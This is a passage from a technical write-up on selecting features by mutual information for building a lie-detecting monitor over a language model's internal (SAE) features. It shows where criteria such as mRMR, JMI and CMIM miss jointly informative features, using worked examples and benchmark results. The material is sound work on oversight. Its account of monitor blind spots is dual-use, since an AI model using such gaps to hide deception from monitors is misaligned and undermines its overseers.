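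In other cases, the penalty for overlap is correct. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, give an example with two features that both average −1 in one class and 1 in the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The features are correlated only because both depend on the label, so their conditional redundancy is zero and mRMR gives exactly the ideal score. The second feature still helps, because averaging the two cuts the lowest possible error rate from 15.9% to 7.9%.

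Guyon and Elisseeff then correlated the noise in the two features. As the noise became identical, the second feature became a copy of the first and stopped helping. High correlation can therefore mean that a feature is redundant or that a monitor needs it to remove a disturbance, and mRMR's penalty does not distinguish between these cases.

The effect of these omissions depends on the type of classifier. A linear probe can use a noise-cancelling feature, because X₁ − X₂ is a weighted sum, but it cannot detect a lie from separate belief and assertion features. If both are coded as 0 or 1, the lies are at (0, 1) and (1, 0) and the honest answers at (0, 0) and (1, 1). No straight line can separate the two groups, because the point (0.5, 0.5) is midway between the two kinds of lie and also midway between the two kinds of honest answer. Since each feature is independent of the label, the best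 weights are zero, and the probe gives every answer the same 5% chance of being a lie.

Leaving out the assertion feature doesn't reduce the accuracy of a monitor that ends in a linear probe, unless the monitor can also compare that feature with the belief, but leaving out a noise-cancelling feature can remove most of the available accuracy. A small decision tree could use either pair of features, and a linear probe could detect lies if the model itself stored the mismatch between assertion and belief as a single feature.

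### When every score is zero

Including conditional redundancy helps only if S already contains one of the two features that carry information jointly. If S contains neither, even the ideal score can be 0 for both, as it is for the two coins at the first step. Macedo and colleagues add two distractors to an equivalent pair, so all four features tie at 0. If the search then chooses a distractor, the remaining three features score 0 again.

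In a large pool, breaking ties at random is unlikely to find such a pair. Suppose two of 82,944 features are the coins and the rest are distractors. A search that uses the ideal score and adds 25 features finds both coins only if it happens to pick one of them in its first 24 choices, which occurs about once in 1,700 runs. The stopping rule from Brown and colleagues returns an empty set because every score is zero at the start, even though the pool completely determines the label.

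The same failure can occur later in the search. Vergara and Estévez give an example in which the label is positive if X₁ is 1 or if X₂ and X₃ differ. All three are fair coins, and X₄ is a copy of X₁. The label has 0.811 bits of entropy. The search first selects X₁ (or its copy), which gives 0.311 bits. Each remaining feature then has an ideal score of zero, because X₄ duplicates X₁, and X₂ and X₃ are informative only together. A search that stops here misses the remaining 0.5 bits. The best classifier using X₁ alone is wrong in 25% of cases, which is no better than always guessing that the label is positive. If the search adds X₂ anyway, X₃ then scores the full 0.5 bits.

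Statisticians call the missing condition faithfulness. In a network of causes and effects, two directly connected variables normally show some dependence. Data are unfaithful when influences cancel so exactly that two connected variables show none, as with each coin and the exclusive-or. Brown and colleagues note that all the criteria they study assume faithfulness when combined with greedy forward selection. Vergara and Estévez report the same limitation in fast algorithms that search for a Markov blanket, the smallest set of features that makes all the others uninformative about the label. These algorithms cannot solve Vergara and Estévez's example either.

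However, a small imbalance in one feature can break the exact cancellation and make the other feature detectable on its own. If X₁ lands heads 60% of the time instead of 50%, X₂ gains 1 − H(0.6) = 0.029 bits of relevance, where H(0.6) is the entropy of the biased coin. X₁ still has none, because X₂ is fair. A search using the ideal score would select X₂ first, after which X₁ would add 0.971 bits.

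Sparse features are much further from balance. Suppose two independent features are each active on 1% of inputs, and the label is positive when exactly one of them is active. The label has 0.140 bits of entropy, and each feature alone provides 0.059 bits about it. The two are almost never active together, so "exactly one" is nearly the same as "at least one", and either feature is good evidence by itself. Many SAE features are this sparse, so an exclusive-or between them would rarely be invisible at the first step. But a feature for whether a model believes a statement could well be active half the time, and then sparsity would not help.

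A faint trace of relevance also has to stand out from sampling noise. Suppose the pool contains about 83,000 distractors that behave like fair coins. With 1,000 examples, the highest-scoring distractor will typically appear to have about 0.014 bits of relevance. A real feature whose partner is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time has 0.029 bits, so it would usually score higher. With 300 examples, the highest distractor score rises to about 0.05 bits, and the real feature is likely to be lost among false ones. The trace also shrinks with the square of the coin's imbalance, so if the coin lands heads 55% of the time, its partner has only 0.007 bits.

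The belief and assertion example can be made less balanced in the same way. Suppose the model lies in 8% of cases when it believes the statement and 2% when it does not, which keeps the average at 5%. Belief now has 0.015 bits of relevance and assertion 0.012. With 1,000 examples, neither clearly scores above the distractor that ranks highest by chance, but with several thousand, the search would probably select belief first. JMI would then give the assertion a score of 0.272 bits. mRMR would still give it −0.714, because the extra relevance is tiny compared with the redundancy penalty. Imbalance can therefore help the search select the first feature, but a criterion that leaves out conditional redundancy can still reject the second.

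Wollstadt and colleagues found in simulations that relevance can be nonzero but too weak to detect. In one test, they drew points from two nested spheres and labeled each point by its sphere. Only points on the outer sphere can have extreme coordinates, so each coordinate should have some relevance, but their significance tests detected none in any single coordinate. A coordinate's information about the label became significant when they conditioned on another coordinate, and it was largest when they conditioned on both of the others.

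A harder test used formulas from the statistician Jerome Friedman, with true features mixed among irrelevant ones. In the third formula, the information was almost entirely synergistic, and forward selection with the ideal score found only 3.5% of the true features, compared with 3.3% for ranking by relevance. Wollstadt and colleagues attribute the failure to synergy, but noise may also have contributed, because they added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to an output that lies between about -1.6 and 1.6 radians. A nearest-neighbour predictor performed badly with every possible subset of features, including the correct one.

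The first formula also contained strong synergy, but selecting by the ideal score found every true feature, while selecting by relevance alone found 81% of them. Those features also carried information individually, so the search had an initial signal to follow.

### Information that takes three features to read

The practical criteria compare a candidate with one selected feature at a time, so they miss any information that appears only when three features are combined.

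Take three fair coins, and let the label be 1 when an odd number of them land heads. This is called parity. Any two coins leave the odds on the label even, because the third can still change the answer. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are already in S. The third coin then determines the label, so its ideal score is 1 bit. The pairwise terms, however, are all zero:

I(X₃; Y) = 0

I(X₃; X₁) = I(X₃; X₂) = 0

I(X₃; X₁ | Y) = I(X₃; X₂ | Y) = 0

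Ranking, MIFS, mRMR, CIFE, JMI and CMIM all compute their scores from these quantities, so they give the third coin a score of 0, the same as a distractor. Reweighting the terms cannot change this, because every term is zero.

Vergara and Estévez derive the part of the ideal score that such criteria discard. Write S₋ⱼ for the selected features other than Xⱼ. For every Xⱼ in S,

I(X; Y | S) = I(X; Y | Xⱼ) + [ I(X; S₋ⱼ | Xⱼ, Y) − I(X; S₋ⱼ | Xⱼ) ]

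Averaging over all members of S turns the first term on the right into the JMI score. JMI leaves out the part in brackets, which measures how the candidate interacts with the rest of S once Xⱼ is known. For the third coin, the JMI part is 0 and the bracket is 1 − 0 = 1, so JMI discards all the information.

A criterion that compared each candidate with two selected features at a time would solve this case, but it would fail with four coins, because any three coins give no information about the parity of all four. Likewise, a criterion that considers any larger fixed number of features together fails when the parity depends on one more coin than that number.

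A search using the ideal score is also less likely to find a group of three than a pair. After it selects one of the three coins, the other two still score zero, so it has to pick two coins by chance instead of one. In the pool of 82,944 features, a search that adds 25 features and breaks ties at random would complete the group about once in four million runs.

Three-way parity can arise from an ordinary conversation. Suppose a model believes or disbelieves a statement, and a user asks either "Is it true?" or "Is it false?" The model replies yes or no. To tell whether the reply is a lie, a monitor needs the belief, the wording and the reply. If both beliefs and both wordings are equally common, and 5% of replies are lies whatever the belief and wording, then any two of these features together carry 0 bits of information about lying, while all three carry 0.286 bits. With belief and wording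 in S, the reply scores zero on every pairwise criterion. This example is also constructed and depends on the same exact balance.

If 90% of the questions ask "Is it true?", a monitor can often assume that wording. Given the belief alone, the reply then provides 0.115 bits about lying, so a pairwise criterion can detect part of the signal. Detecting the rest still requires knowing the wording. Varying the wording evenly across a dataset is otherwise good practice, but it would make the signal harder for pairwise selection to find.

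### When other selected features hide the right partner

Even when two features are enough, a pairwise criterion has to combine the comparison that matters with all the others. Return to the two coins and their exclusive-or, and suppose S contains one coin and one distractor. The second coin adds 1 bit to the first coin and 0 bits to the distractor. JMI averages the two, while CMIM takes the smaller:

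JMI: (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5

CMIM: min(1, 0) = 0

The ideal score is 1. JMI still ranks the second coin above another distractor, but CMIM gives them the same score. Macedo and colleagues use this case to show that CMIM can penalise the complementary information it was meant to capture. Taking the minimum works well against copies, but a feature that is informative only in combination with one other feature scores zero if S contains any unrelated feature.

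JMIM, a later variant, fails for the same reason. It pairs a candidate with each selected feature, measures how much information each pair provides about the label, and takes the smallest amount as the candidate's score. The second coin and the distractor together provide none, so JMIM also gives the second coin a score of 0.

Under JMI, the loss grows as S gets larger. If S contains one coin and nine distractors, the second coin scores only 0.1 bits. That is still more than any further distractor would score, but a mediocre feature that adds a little to every comparison can score higher.

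The partner's score depends on when the first coin enters S. If the first coin is the first feature in S, its partner scores the full 1 bit at the next step. If the first coin enters tenth, its partner's score starts at 0.1 bits. A strong pair is therefore most at risk of being dropped when neither member has much relevance alone, because the first of them then tends to enter late.

In a more realistic example, S contains nine ordinary lie detectors, each active on 30% of lies and 2% of honest answers, with independent errors. Their activations depend only on whether the answer is a lie. As before, lies make up 5% of cases and are independent of belief. A developer then adds the belief feature by hand, and the next choice is between the assertion feature and a tenth ordinary detector.

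| Criterion | Assertion | Tenth detector | Next pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal score | 0.093 | 0.010 | Assertion |
| mRMR | −0.071 | 0.031 | Tenth detector |
| JMI | 0.029 | 0.031 | Tenth detector |
| CMIM | 0 | 0.030 | Tenth detector |
| CIFE | 0.286 | −0.013 | Assertion |

The nine detectors leave 0.093 bits of uncertainty about the label. The assertion would remove all of it, because belief and assertion together determine whether the answer is a lie. A tenth detector would remove only 0.010 bits, yet its JMI score is slightly higher. The assertion adds 0.286 bits to the belief feature but nothing to any of the nine detectors, so its average over S is 0.029 bits. The tenth detector adds about 0.03 bits to each feature in S, which gives it a slightly higher average even though much of the information it adds is the same each time.

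CMIM makes the same choice by a wider margin. Vergara and Estévez report that CMIM-2, which replaces CMIM's minimum with an average, generally outperformed CMIM on artificial and benchmark data. Macedo and colleagues point out that CMIM-2 is the same as JMI. Averaging therefore seems safer than taking the minimum, although it gives the wrong answer here.

CIFE chooses correctly because it sums the comparisons. The nine zeros do not lower the total, so the assertion scores 0.286 bits. This is about three times too high because CIFE does not account for the information the nine detectors already provide. CIFE also scores the tenth detector below zero, although adding it would help, because of the overscaled redundancy described earlier.

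## When greedy selection is near-optimal, and what a search for combinations costs

In most of the failures above, a feature is worth more when added to the selected set S than it is by itself. Greedy selection would be much safer if other features could never increase a feature's value in this way, and a precise version of this condition comes with a guarantee.

### Diminishing returns

A function that gives every set a value is submodular if adding an item to a set helps at least as much as adding it to any larger set that contains the first one. Krause and Guestrin (2005), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, use the example of thermometers in a building, where a new one helps most when there are few others. For information about a label, the condition is

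I(X; Y | S) ≥ I(X; Y | T) whenever T contains S

Krause and Guestrin prove that this holds when the features are independent of one another given the label, which is also the assumption behind the naive Bayes classifier. Under that assumption, once the label is known, S says nothing more about X, so

I(X; Y | S) = H(X | S) − H(X | Y)

The second term does not depend on S. Extra knowledge never raises average uncertainty, so as S grows, the first term, and therefore the information X adds, can only decrease or stay the same.

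Diminishing returns limit how far a greedy search can fall behind. Suppose the best set of k features gives OPT bits about the label. If the search added that whole set to S, it would gain at least OPT − I(S; Y), which is the gap still to close. With diminishing returns, this joint gain is no larger than the sum of what the k features would each add to S separately. At least one of them must therefore close 1/k of the gap, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After k steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of OPT, so

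I(S; Y) ≥ [1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ] OPT > (1 − 1/e) OPT ≈ 0.63 OPT

Nemhauser and colleagues proved this bound in 1978 for submodular functions in general. *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that the bound is better for small sets. The guarantee is 100% for one feature, 75% for two and 65% for ten. A developer can also improve the guarantee by selecting more features. By the same argument, 50 greedily selected features give at least 86% of the information in the best 25.

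Krause and Guestrin also prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant fraction of the optimum above 1 − 1/e. Their proof uses a target made up of many separate variables, so it does not show whether the same limit holds for a single yes-or-no label.

The guarantee applies to a search that uses the ideal score, I(X; Y | S), but not to one that uses the pairwise criteria. Independence given the label also makes the ideal score much easier to estimate. The joint probabilities can be calculated from the label's probability and each feature's probabilities within each class, so ten binary features and a binary label need 21 numbers instead of 2,048. A developer can then simulate examples from these numbers and calculate the conditional entropies. Krause and Guestrin's bounds imply that fewer than 20,000 simulated examples are enough to estimate the conditional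 entropy of a binary feature to within 0.01 bits with 95% confidence.

In a test of the method on temperature sensors in a research lab, five sensors chosen for their information about regional temperatures gave more accurate predictions than up to 20 sensors chosen only for being hard to predict from one another. On highway traffic data, sensors chosen in the second way gave slightly less information about the target than randomly chosen ones. mRMR has the same risk, because its penalty for overlap between features can dominate the choice when the label is rare.

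### Where the condition fails

Krause and Guestrin give the exclusive-or of two coin flips as a counterexample, because the second coin adds more information once the first is known than it does alone. A greedy search can miss both coins, so it is not guaranteed to capture any fraction above zero of the information in the best set.

The identity from Van Santen and colleagues shows that two features can have synergy and still satisfy diminishing returns, as long as their redundant information is at least as large as their synergy. Independence given the label is sufficient for this but not necessary. For example, an exact copy of a selected feature violates that independence, but it adds no further information, so diminishing returns still hold.

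It is not enough for features to be independent given the label and some other variable. In the earlier noise-cancelling example, X₁ measured deception plus a disturbance and X₂ measured the disturbance alone. The two features are independent given both deception and the disturbance, so adding features gives diminishing returns in information about deception and the disturbance together, but not in information about deception alone. Internal features probably often resemble this case, because prompt length, topic and language affect many of them regardless of the label.

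### What survives for linear prediction

Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, replace the yes-or-no condition with a number. They study forward selection for linear regression, scored by R², the fraction of the target's variance that a weighted sum of the chosen features explains. Their submodularity ratio, γ, compares what features add separately with what they add together:

γ = min (sum of the separate gains) / (joint gain)

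The minimum is over all groups of up to k features and all subsets of the selected set to which they could be added. If γ is at least 1, returns diminish. If γ is lower, the argument above still works, except that the best remaining feature closes at least γ/k of the gap instead of 1/k. Forward selection then reaches at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best possible R², which is 39% when γ is 0.5 and 10% when γ is 0.1.

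In the noise-cancelling example, X₁ alone has an R² of 0.50, X₂ has 0, and the pair has 0.99, so the ratio is 0.50. Forward selection does better than the guarantee here because it picks X₁ and then X₂. If the disturbance has a variance of 4 instead of 1, X₁'s R² and the ratio both fall to 0.20, which lowers the guarantee to 18%. Das and Kempe had already shown that R² is fully submodular when there are no "conditional suppressors", the statistical term for noise-cancelling features.

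High correlation alone does little harm to greedy selection. Das and Kempe prove that γ is never below the smallest eigenvalue of the relevant correlation matrices, which approaches 0 when one feature is nearly a weighted sum of others. But γ can be much larger. If two features are near-copies that differ only by irrelevant noise, the eigenvalue is close to 0 while γ is close to 1. In their experiments, the smallest eigenvalues were close to 0 but γ was significantly larger, which helps explain why greedy methods often work well on highly correlated data.

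Near-copies are dangerous when the small difference between them predicts the target, as with U and U − 0.01V from Macedo and colleagues. If V is the target, U has an R² of 0 and U − 0.01V has an R² of 0.0001, but together they predict V perfectly. The ratio is 0.0001, so the guarantee is practically useless. Two decoys with an R² of 0.001 each would be enough to make a greedy search for two features miss the pair.

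Plain ranking has a weaker guarantee. Das and Kempe obtain it by dividing γ by the largest eigenvalue found in the correlation matrix of any k features. That eigenvalue is close to k if the pool contains k near-copies, so for 25 features the guarantee can be as low as 4% even when γ is 1.

These results concern a numerical target and squared error. *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity* (2016) extends the approach to likelihood functions beyond linear regression, bringing it closer to the logistic classifiers often used as probes. But a developer usually cannot check the guarantee directly, because γ is a minimum over an enormous number of sets.

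### No shortcut to the best set

Greedy selection may miss the best set even when it is guaranteed to reach a certain fraction of the best value. Cover and Van Campenhout (1977) proved in *On the Possible Orderings in the Measurement Selection Problem* that any ranking of the feature subsets by error rate can occur in a problem with two normally distributed classes, provided that no set does worse than one of its own subsets. The performance of some sets can therefore reveal little about others.

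So even if a developer knew the exact ranking of all pairs, the triples could still rank in any order, and the best triple might contain no feature from the best pair. Cover and Van Campenhout concluded that "no known nonexhaustive sequential" procedure is optimal, even for normal data. Their theorem shows that such problems exist but doesn't show how common they are.

Greedy selection can miss the best set even when features are independent given the label. In *Pre-Selection of Independent Binary Features*, Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues (2012) cite Toussaint's result that the best single feature may not belong to the best pair, even with independent binary features and equally common classes. Letting the search replace features it has already chosen may not help either. *A Distance-Based Branch and Bound Feature Selection Algorithm* (2012) gives an example in which a greedy search selects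 five features of one type, and replacing any one or two of them doesn't improve the set, though a better set of five exists.

In *Feature Selection from High-Dimensional Data with Very Low Sample Size* (2020), Kuncheva and colleagues note that only exhaustive procedures, among which they include branch and bound, guarantee the best set. Branch and bound can skip some sets because removing features cannot lower the error of an ideal classifier. If a set of 20 features does worse than the best set of ten found so far, the search can ignore every set of ten within it. In the worst case, this saves little computation. When each set requires training a classifier, Kuncheva and colleagues put the limit for exhaustive search at around 15 features in the whole pool.

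### More information, more errors

The 63% guarantee applies to information in bits, but the users of a monitor care about missed cases and false alarms. Bounds by Fano and by Hellman and Raviv loosely relate the remaining uncertainty, H(Y | S), to the lowest possible error rate, e. For a binary label, the entropy H(e) is at least H(Y | S), and e is at most H(Y | S) / 2.

Suppose the best ten features determine a balanced label completely, and so predict it without error. Greedy selection is then certain to find at least 0.65 of the label's one bit of information, which could leave 0.35 bits of uncertainty. With that much uncertainty, the error rate could be anywhere from about 6.5% to 17%.

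Error rates also may not have diminishing returns, even when information does. In an example from Kuncheva and colleagues, one class makes up 30% of cases. The first feature is active in 15% of that class and 75% of the other, and the second is active in 90% and 30%, respectively. The two features are independent within each class.

| Features used | Information (bits) | Lowest error rate |
|---|---|---|
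| None | 0 | 30% |
| First | 0.235 | 22% |
| Second | 0.241 | 24% |
| Both | 0.408 | 12.3% |

The second feature gives 0.241 bits alone but adds only 0.173 bits after the first, as expected. Yet it cuts the error rate by 6 points alone and by 9.7 points after the first. Selecting by information and selecting by error rate also lead to different first features, as in the examples from Naghibi and colleagues.

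A greedy search can miss useful features entirely when a wrong decision loses more than a correct one gains. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) describes two signals that each agree with a balanced label 75% of the time, with independent errors. A correct decision scores 1, a wrong one loses 3, and leaving the case undecided scores 0. Acting on one signal scores 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0 on average, so neither signal has value alone. With both, one can decide only when they agree, which scores 9/16 − 3/16 = 0.375 on average. A monitor that can refer uncertain cases to a second check has a similar choice of actions. If a developer selected features by their average score, a greedy search would find no gain from adding either signal, whereas the first would add 0.189 bits of mutual information and the second a further 0.143.

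### The number of combinations

Scoring combinations directly is the obvious way to find the ones greedy selection misses, but the time this takes depends on their size. The table below assumes a dictionary of 16,384 SAE features and a computer that scores a million sets per second. The last column gives the highest score that chance alone would typically produce on 1,000 examples with a balanced label, if every feature were a fair coin flip unrelated to the label.

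| Features per set | Number of sets | Time to score all | Highest score by chance (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,384 | under a second | 0.012 |
| 2 | 134 million | 2 minutes | 0.029 |
| 3 | 733 billion | 8 days | 0.051 |
| 4 | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 95 years | 0.078 |

A search over pairs is therefore feasible, and one over triples is possible with enough computers, but the results need a strict threshold. A conventional test, which accepts one in twenty worthless candidates, would accept nearly 7 million worthless pairs and 37 billion worthless triples. Keeping the chance of accepting even one worthless pair below 5% requires a significance level of about 4 in 10 billion for each pair.

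A strong combination would still stand out. Two coins that determine a balanced label give 1 bit, more than 30 times the highest chance score for a pair. A pair that gives only 0.02 bits could not be distinguished from pairs that score as high by chance, even though a single feature with the same score would be detectable. The threshold rises slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of sets. *Beam Search for Feature Selection* (2022) gives a bound of the same form, in which the expected excess error of the best-looking classifier and subset grows with the square root of that logarithm divided by the number of examples. Each extra feature per set multiplies the computation by thousands but adds only moderately to the data required.

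With very few examples, even this may be too much. *Feature Selection from High-Dimensional Data with Very Low Sample Size* warns that a search guided by imperfect error estimates often selects spurious sets, and it recommends ranking the features and keeping the best. For a developer with a few dozen confirmed lies, ranking avoids many false combinations, but it also means not searching for the true ones.

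After every pair has been scored, the pairs also have to be combined into a larger set. *Efficient Approximate Solutions to Mutual Information Based Global Feature Selection* (Venkateswara, Lade and colleagues, 2017) treats this as choosing k features that maximise a sum of relevances and pairwise conditional information. The problem is NP-hard, so the paper uses approximations. One of the established methods it tested ran out of memory at around 700 features, although others scaled much better.

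### Parities and the limits of computation

Parity is the extreme case of a joint signal. In learning sparse parities, the label is the parity of k hidden coins in a pool of N, and the task is to find those coins. Any incomplete set of them gives 0 bits about the label, so partial progress can't guide the search.

Finding the right triple takes a lot of computation but few examples. A wrong triple matches each label with probability one half, so it matches 50 labels in a row about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. Even with 733 billion triples, 50 error-free examples are almost certainly enough to identify the right one, but finding it by trial still requires testing the triples.

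If the labels contain no errors, Gaussian elimination can find the parity without a search. Each example gives an equation modulo 2, with one unknown per feature that records whether the feature belongs to the parity. Slightly more than 16,384 examples usually determine all the unknowns, and a computer can solve the equations quickly for any k.

Even a few wrong labels make this method fail, because elimination adds equations together and the errors accumulate. If 5% of labels are wrong, the sum of 100 equations has only a 50.001% chance of being correct. Some algorithms for noisy parities are faster than trying every set, but the running times of the well-known ones still grow as N raised to a power proportional to k.

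Selection by mutual information faces a stricter limit because it uses the data only through averages over examples. If those averages have a fixed precision, any such method provably needs a number of them that grows in proportion to the number of candidate sets. A better formula for scoring features therefore cannot make large parities easy to find. But exact parity is a worst case, and as with the lopsided coins, a small imbalance can give the search a place to start.

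### Estimation bias and rare labels

All these scores come from samples, and estimates of mutual information are too high on average. Call each combination of feature values a cell. Even if the features are useless, chance makes the share of positive examples vary from cell to cell, and any variation raises the estimate. With N examples, the average excess is approximately

bias ≈ (cells − 1)(classes − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

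Two features with ten bins each form 100 cells. With two classes and 6,000 examples, the predicted bias is 99 / 8,318, or about 0.012 bits. This bias is minor for a balanced label, but a label that is true in 0.1% of cases has only 0.011 bits of entropy, so the bias is larger than the most information any feature could give about it.

That is impossible, since an estimate cannot exceed the entropy of the label in the sample. The formula assumes that every cell contains a reasonable number of examples from each class. Here, 6,000 examples include about six positives, or 0.06 per cell. If the cells are equally full, the six positives usually fall in six different cells, and the true bias is about 0.004 bits. The formula gives three times that, but chance alone still produces an estimate of more than a third of the label's entropy.

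Bias also distorts comparisons between features. Two binary features form four cells, and their bias at 6,000 examples is only 0.0004 bits. Estimates are inflated more for features that are active on most inputs and fill all ten bins than for SAE features that are nearly always zero. One alternative is to calculate the uncertainty of each estimate. *Robust Feature Selection by Mutual Information Distributions* derives an exact mean and an approximate variance for mutual information in a Bayesian framework, and its method outperformed selection by the usual estimate on several real datasets.

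For the ideal score, the bias grows with the selected set S. If S contains ten binary features and all 1,024 combinations occur, the formula gives a bias of 0.12 bits at 6,000 examples for a binary candidate that adds no information. Errors of this size undermine the greedy guarantee. Krause and Guestrin show that if each estimated gain is wrong by up to ε bits, the information guaranteed for k selected features falls by up to 2kε. With 25 features and errors of 0.01 bits, that is 0.5 bits, or half the entropy of a balanced binary label.

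Balancing the sample helps if it adds positive examples. With 3,000 positives and 3,000 negatives, the bias for 100 cells is still 0.012 bits, but the label now has 1 bit of entropy, so the bias is only about 1% of that entropy. Discarding negatives until they match the six positives also raises the entropy to 1 bit, but leaves only 12 examples for 100 cells, so almost any pair of features will seem to predict the label.

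Balancing does not affect whether features are independent within each class, so the condition behind the 63% guarantee is unchanged. But balancing does change which features look best, as the earlier pair from Naghibi and colleagues shows when lies are the class to detect.

| Share of lies | Detects half, no false alarms (bits) | Detects all, 20% false alarms (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.311 | 0.610 |
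| 0.1% | 0.0052 | 0.0023 |

In a balanced sample, the second feature gives almost twice as much information as the first. When lies make up 0.1% of answers, it gives less than half as much, because only about one in 200 of the answers it flags is a lie. A developer can correct for this by measuring how often each feature fires within each class of the balanced sample, then using the real share of lies to calculate mutual information. The correction requires a good estimate of that share, and the lies in the sample have to resemble those that occur when the monitor is in use.

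## Tests on data where the useful features are known

On a constructed dataset, researchers know which features carry information about the label, so they can count how many of those features and how many distractors each criterion selects. The standard constructed dataset for testing joint information is MADELON, one of five used in a 2003 competition that drew 78 research groups. Guyon, Gunn and colleagues write in *Result Analysis of the NIPS 2003 Feature Selection Challenge* that they constructed it to show the difficulty of selecting features "when no feature is informative by itself". That description is too strong, which affects how the results should be interpreted.

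### How MADELON is built

According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository (2008), the examples in MADELON form 32 clusters, one at each corner of a five-dimensional hypercube. Each cluster has a random label, positive or negative. The five coordinates are the basic informative features. The dataset also includes 15 linear combinations of them and 480 distractors, for a total of 500 features in shuffled order. It has 2,000 training examples, 600 validation examples and 1,800 test examples, with equal numbers of positives and negatives in each group.

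If the label were the exact parity of the five coordinates, no four of them would carry any information about it. Random labels are rarely so well balanced. When 16 clusters are positive and 16 negative, any one coordinate splits the clusters into two halves of 16, and the chance that each half contains exactly eight positives is only about 28%. A nine-to-seven split of the positives gives the coordinate up to 0.011 bits of relevance, and a ten-to-six split gives up to 0.046. With 2,000 examples, a feature split at its median needs only about 0.005 bits to be significant at the 5% level after correction for 500 candidates.

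In *MDFS*, Piliszek, Mnich and colleagues (2018) tested MADELON's features individually and found that 13 of the 20 informative ones were significant. Scoring each feature by the most information it adds to any one other feature revealed 19, and scoring it by the most it adds to any pair revealed all 20. The three features that ranked highest in this last test were not significant when tested individually. MADELON therefore contains strong joint signals, but most of its useful features also carry some signal on their own, which a greedy search can detect at its first step.

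In the same tests, searching a pool of only 500 features on 16 processor cores took 0.01 seconds when features were tested individually, 0.44 seconds for groups of two, 42 seconds for groups of three, two hours for groups of four and 249 hours for groups of five. A version for graphics processors reduced the time for groups of five to one hour.

### A penalty that did more harm than low relevance

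Brown and colleagues used MADELON to compare the criteria. They estimated the scores by sorting each feature's values into ten bins, ranked the top 20 features under each criterion, and used the validation examples to decide how many to keep. The classifier gave each test example the majority label of its three nearest neighbours in the training data. The table shows the balanced error rate, which is the average of the error rates on positives and on negatives.

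| Criterion | Balanced error | Features kept | Distractors among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| JMI | 9.5% | 16 | 0 |
| CIFE | 9.5% | 19 | 0 |
| Ranking (MIM) | 10.8% | 11 | 0 |
| CMIM | 11.8% | 11 | 0 |
| Estimated ideal score | 21.4% | 4 | 0 |
| mRMR | 35.8% | 17 | 14 |
| MIFS | 46.1% | 13 | 12 |

mRMR adds a redundancy penalty to plain ranking, which raises the error from 10.8% to 35.8%. JMI also adds a conditional redundancy term, which lowers the error to 9.5%. Plain ranking found 11 informative features and no distractors, so the useful features had enough relevance for a search to find them. mRMR missed most of them because it has no term to offset its redundancy penalty.

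Even a small penalty was enough to rank a useful feature below a distractor. A feature with 0.03 bits of relevance ranks below a distractor once its average overlap with the selected set exceeds 0.03 bits, and two normally distributed features overlap that much at a correlation of only 0.2. Many of MADELON's linear combinations overlap far more than this because they are built from the same five coordinates, whereas the distractors don't overlap with any other feature and so avoid the penalty.

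The small differences at the top of the table are weaker evidence. With 1,800 test examples, an error rate near 10% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so JMI's lead of 1.3 points over ranking could be due to chance. The competition's organisers got an error of 10% with the same kind of classifier on the best possible set of features, so there was little room for any criterion to improve.

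The 15 linear combinations probably helped ranking do well even though it overlooks some of the strongest joint features. A combination can be visible by itself and also carry information about a coordinate that isn't visible by itself, so the 11 visible features may together cover all five dimensions. A combination can even turn a joint signal into one that a single feature carries. For example, if the label is the exclusive-or of two coordinates that are each +1 or −1, their sum is 0 for every positive and ±2 for every negative. Ranking might have done much worse on a pool that held only the five coordinates and the distractors.

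The estimated ideal score failed for a different reason. It chose no distractors, but after it had chosen seven features, every remaining candidate looked equally irrelevant. Validation favoured keeping only the first four, which are too few to cover a five-dimensional hypercube. With ten bins each, four features already have five times as many possible combinations of values as there are training examples. JMI, CIFE and CMIM therefore did better in this test than the score they approximate.

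Even with a perfect selection of features, a linear probe would have done poorly on MADELON, because a flat boundary can seldom separate random labels on the corners of a hypercube. Guyon and colleagues report that the best-ranked groups using kernel methods all chose a nonlinear kernel for this dataset.

MADELON uses a single draw of random labels, and another draw could give its features more or less individual relevance. The scikit-learn function *make_classification* uses an algorithm adapted from the MADELON design, so a developer can generate many similar datasets and see how much the ranking of the criteria varies.

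### Ordinary data and handwriting

The ordering changes on data that was not designed to require joint features. Brown and colleagues compared nine criteria on 15 public datasets, each with 13 to 256 features and 32 to 6,435 examples. They resampled each dataset 50 times, selected features from each sample, and measured the nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy on the examples left out. They also ran the MADELON procedure on the GISETTE handwriting dataset, which has 5,000 features, 30% of them distractors.

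| Criterion | Average accuracy rank on 15 datasets (1 is best) | Balanced error on GISETTE |
|---|---|---|
| JMI | 2.6 | 3.5% |
| mRMR | 3.6 | 2.9% |
| CMIM | 4.5 | 2.9% |
| Ranking (MIM) | 5.4 | 4.2% |
| CIFE | 5.9 | 6.9% |
| MIFS | 6.5 | 42.0% |

mRMR, which was nearly the worst on MADELON, came second on the ordinary datasets. What mattered most there was whether a criterion divides its penalties by the size of the selected set. mRMR is MIFS with that division, and it ranks 2.9 places higher. JMI is CIFE with the same division, and it ranks 3.3 places higher. Conditional redundancy, the term that separates JMI from mRMR, is worth only one place. Brown and colleagues conclude that balancing relevance against redundancy is "far more important" than including the conditional term.

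Fifteen datasets are too few to separate the leading criteria. At 99% confidence, JMI was more accurate than MIFS but did not differ significantly from mRMR or plain ranking. The advantage of mRMR over MIFS was significant only at 90%.

On GISETTE, mRMR made slightly fewer errors than JMI, and neither selected any distractors, whereas 117 of the 200 features MIFS selected were distractors. The estimated ideal score did poorly even with 6,000 training examples. Two of the ten features it kept were distractors, and its error was 8.1%. These results show that a criterion that ignores conditional redundancy can do well on ordinary data. But using mRMR instead of JMI added 26 percentage points of error on MADELON, while using JMI instead of mRMR added only 0.6 points on GISETTE. A developer who does not know which criterion suits their data therefore has good reason to prefer JMI.

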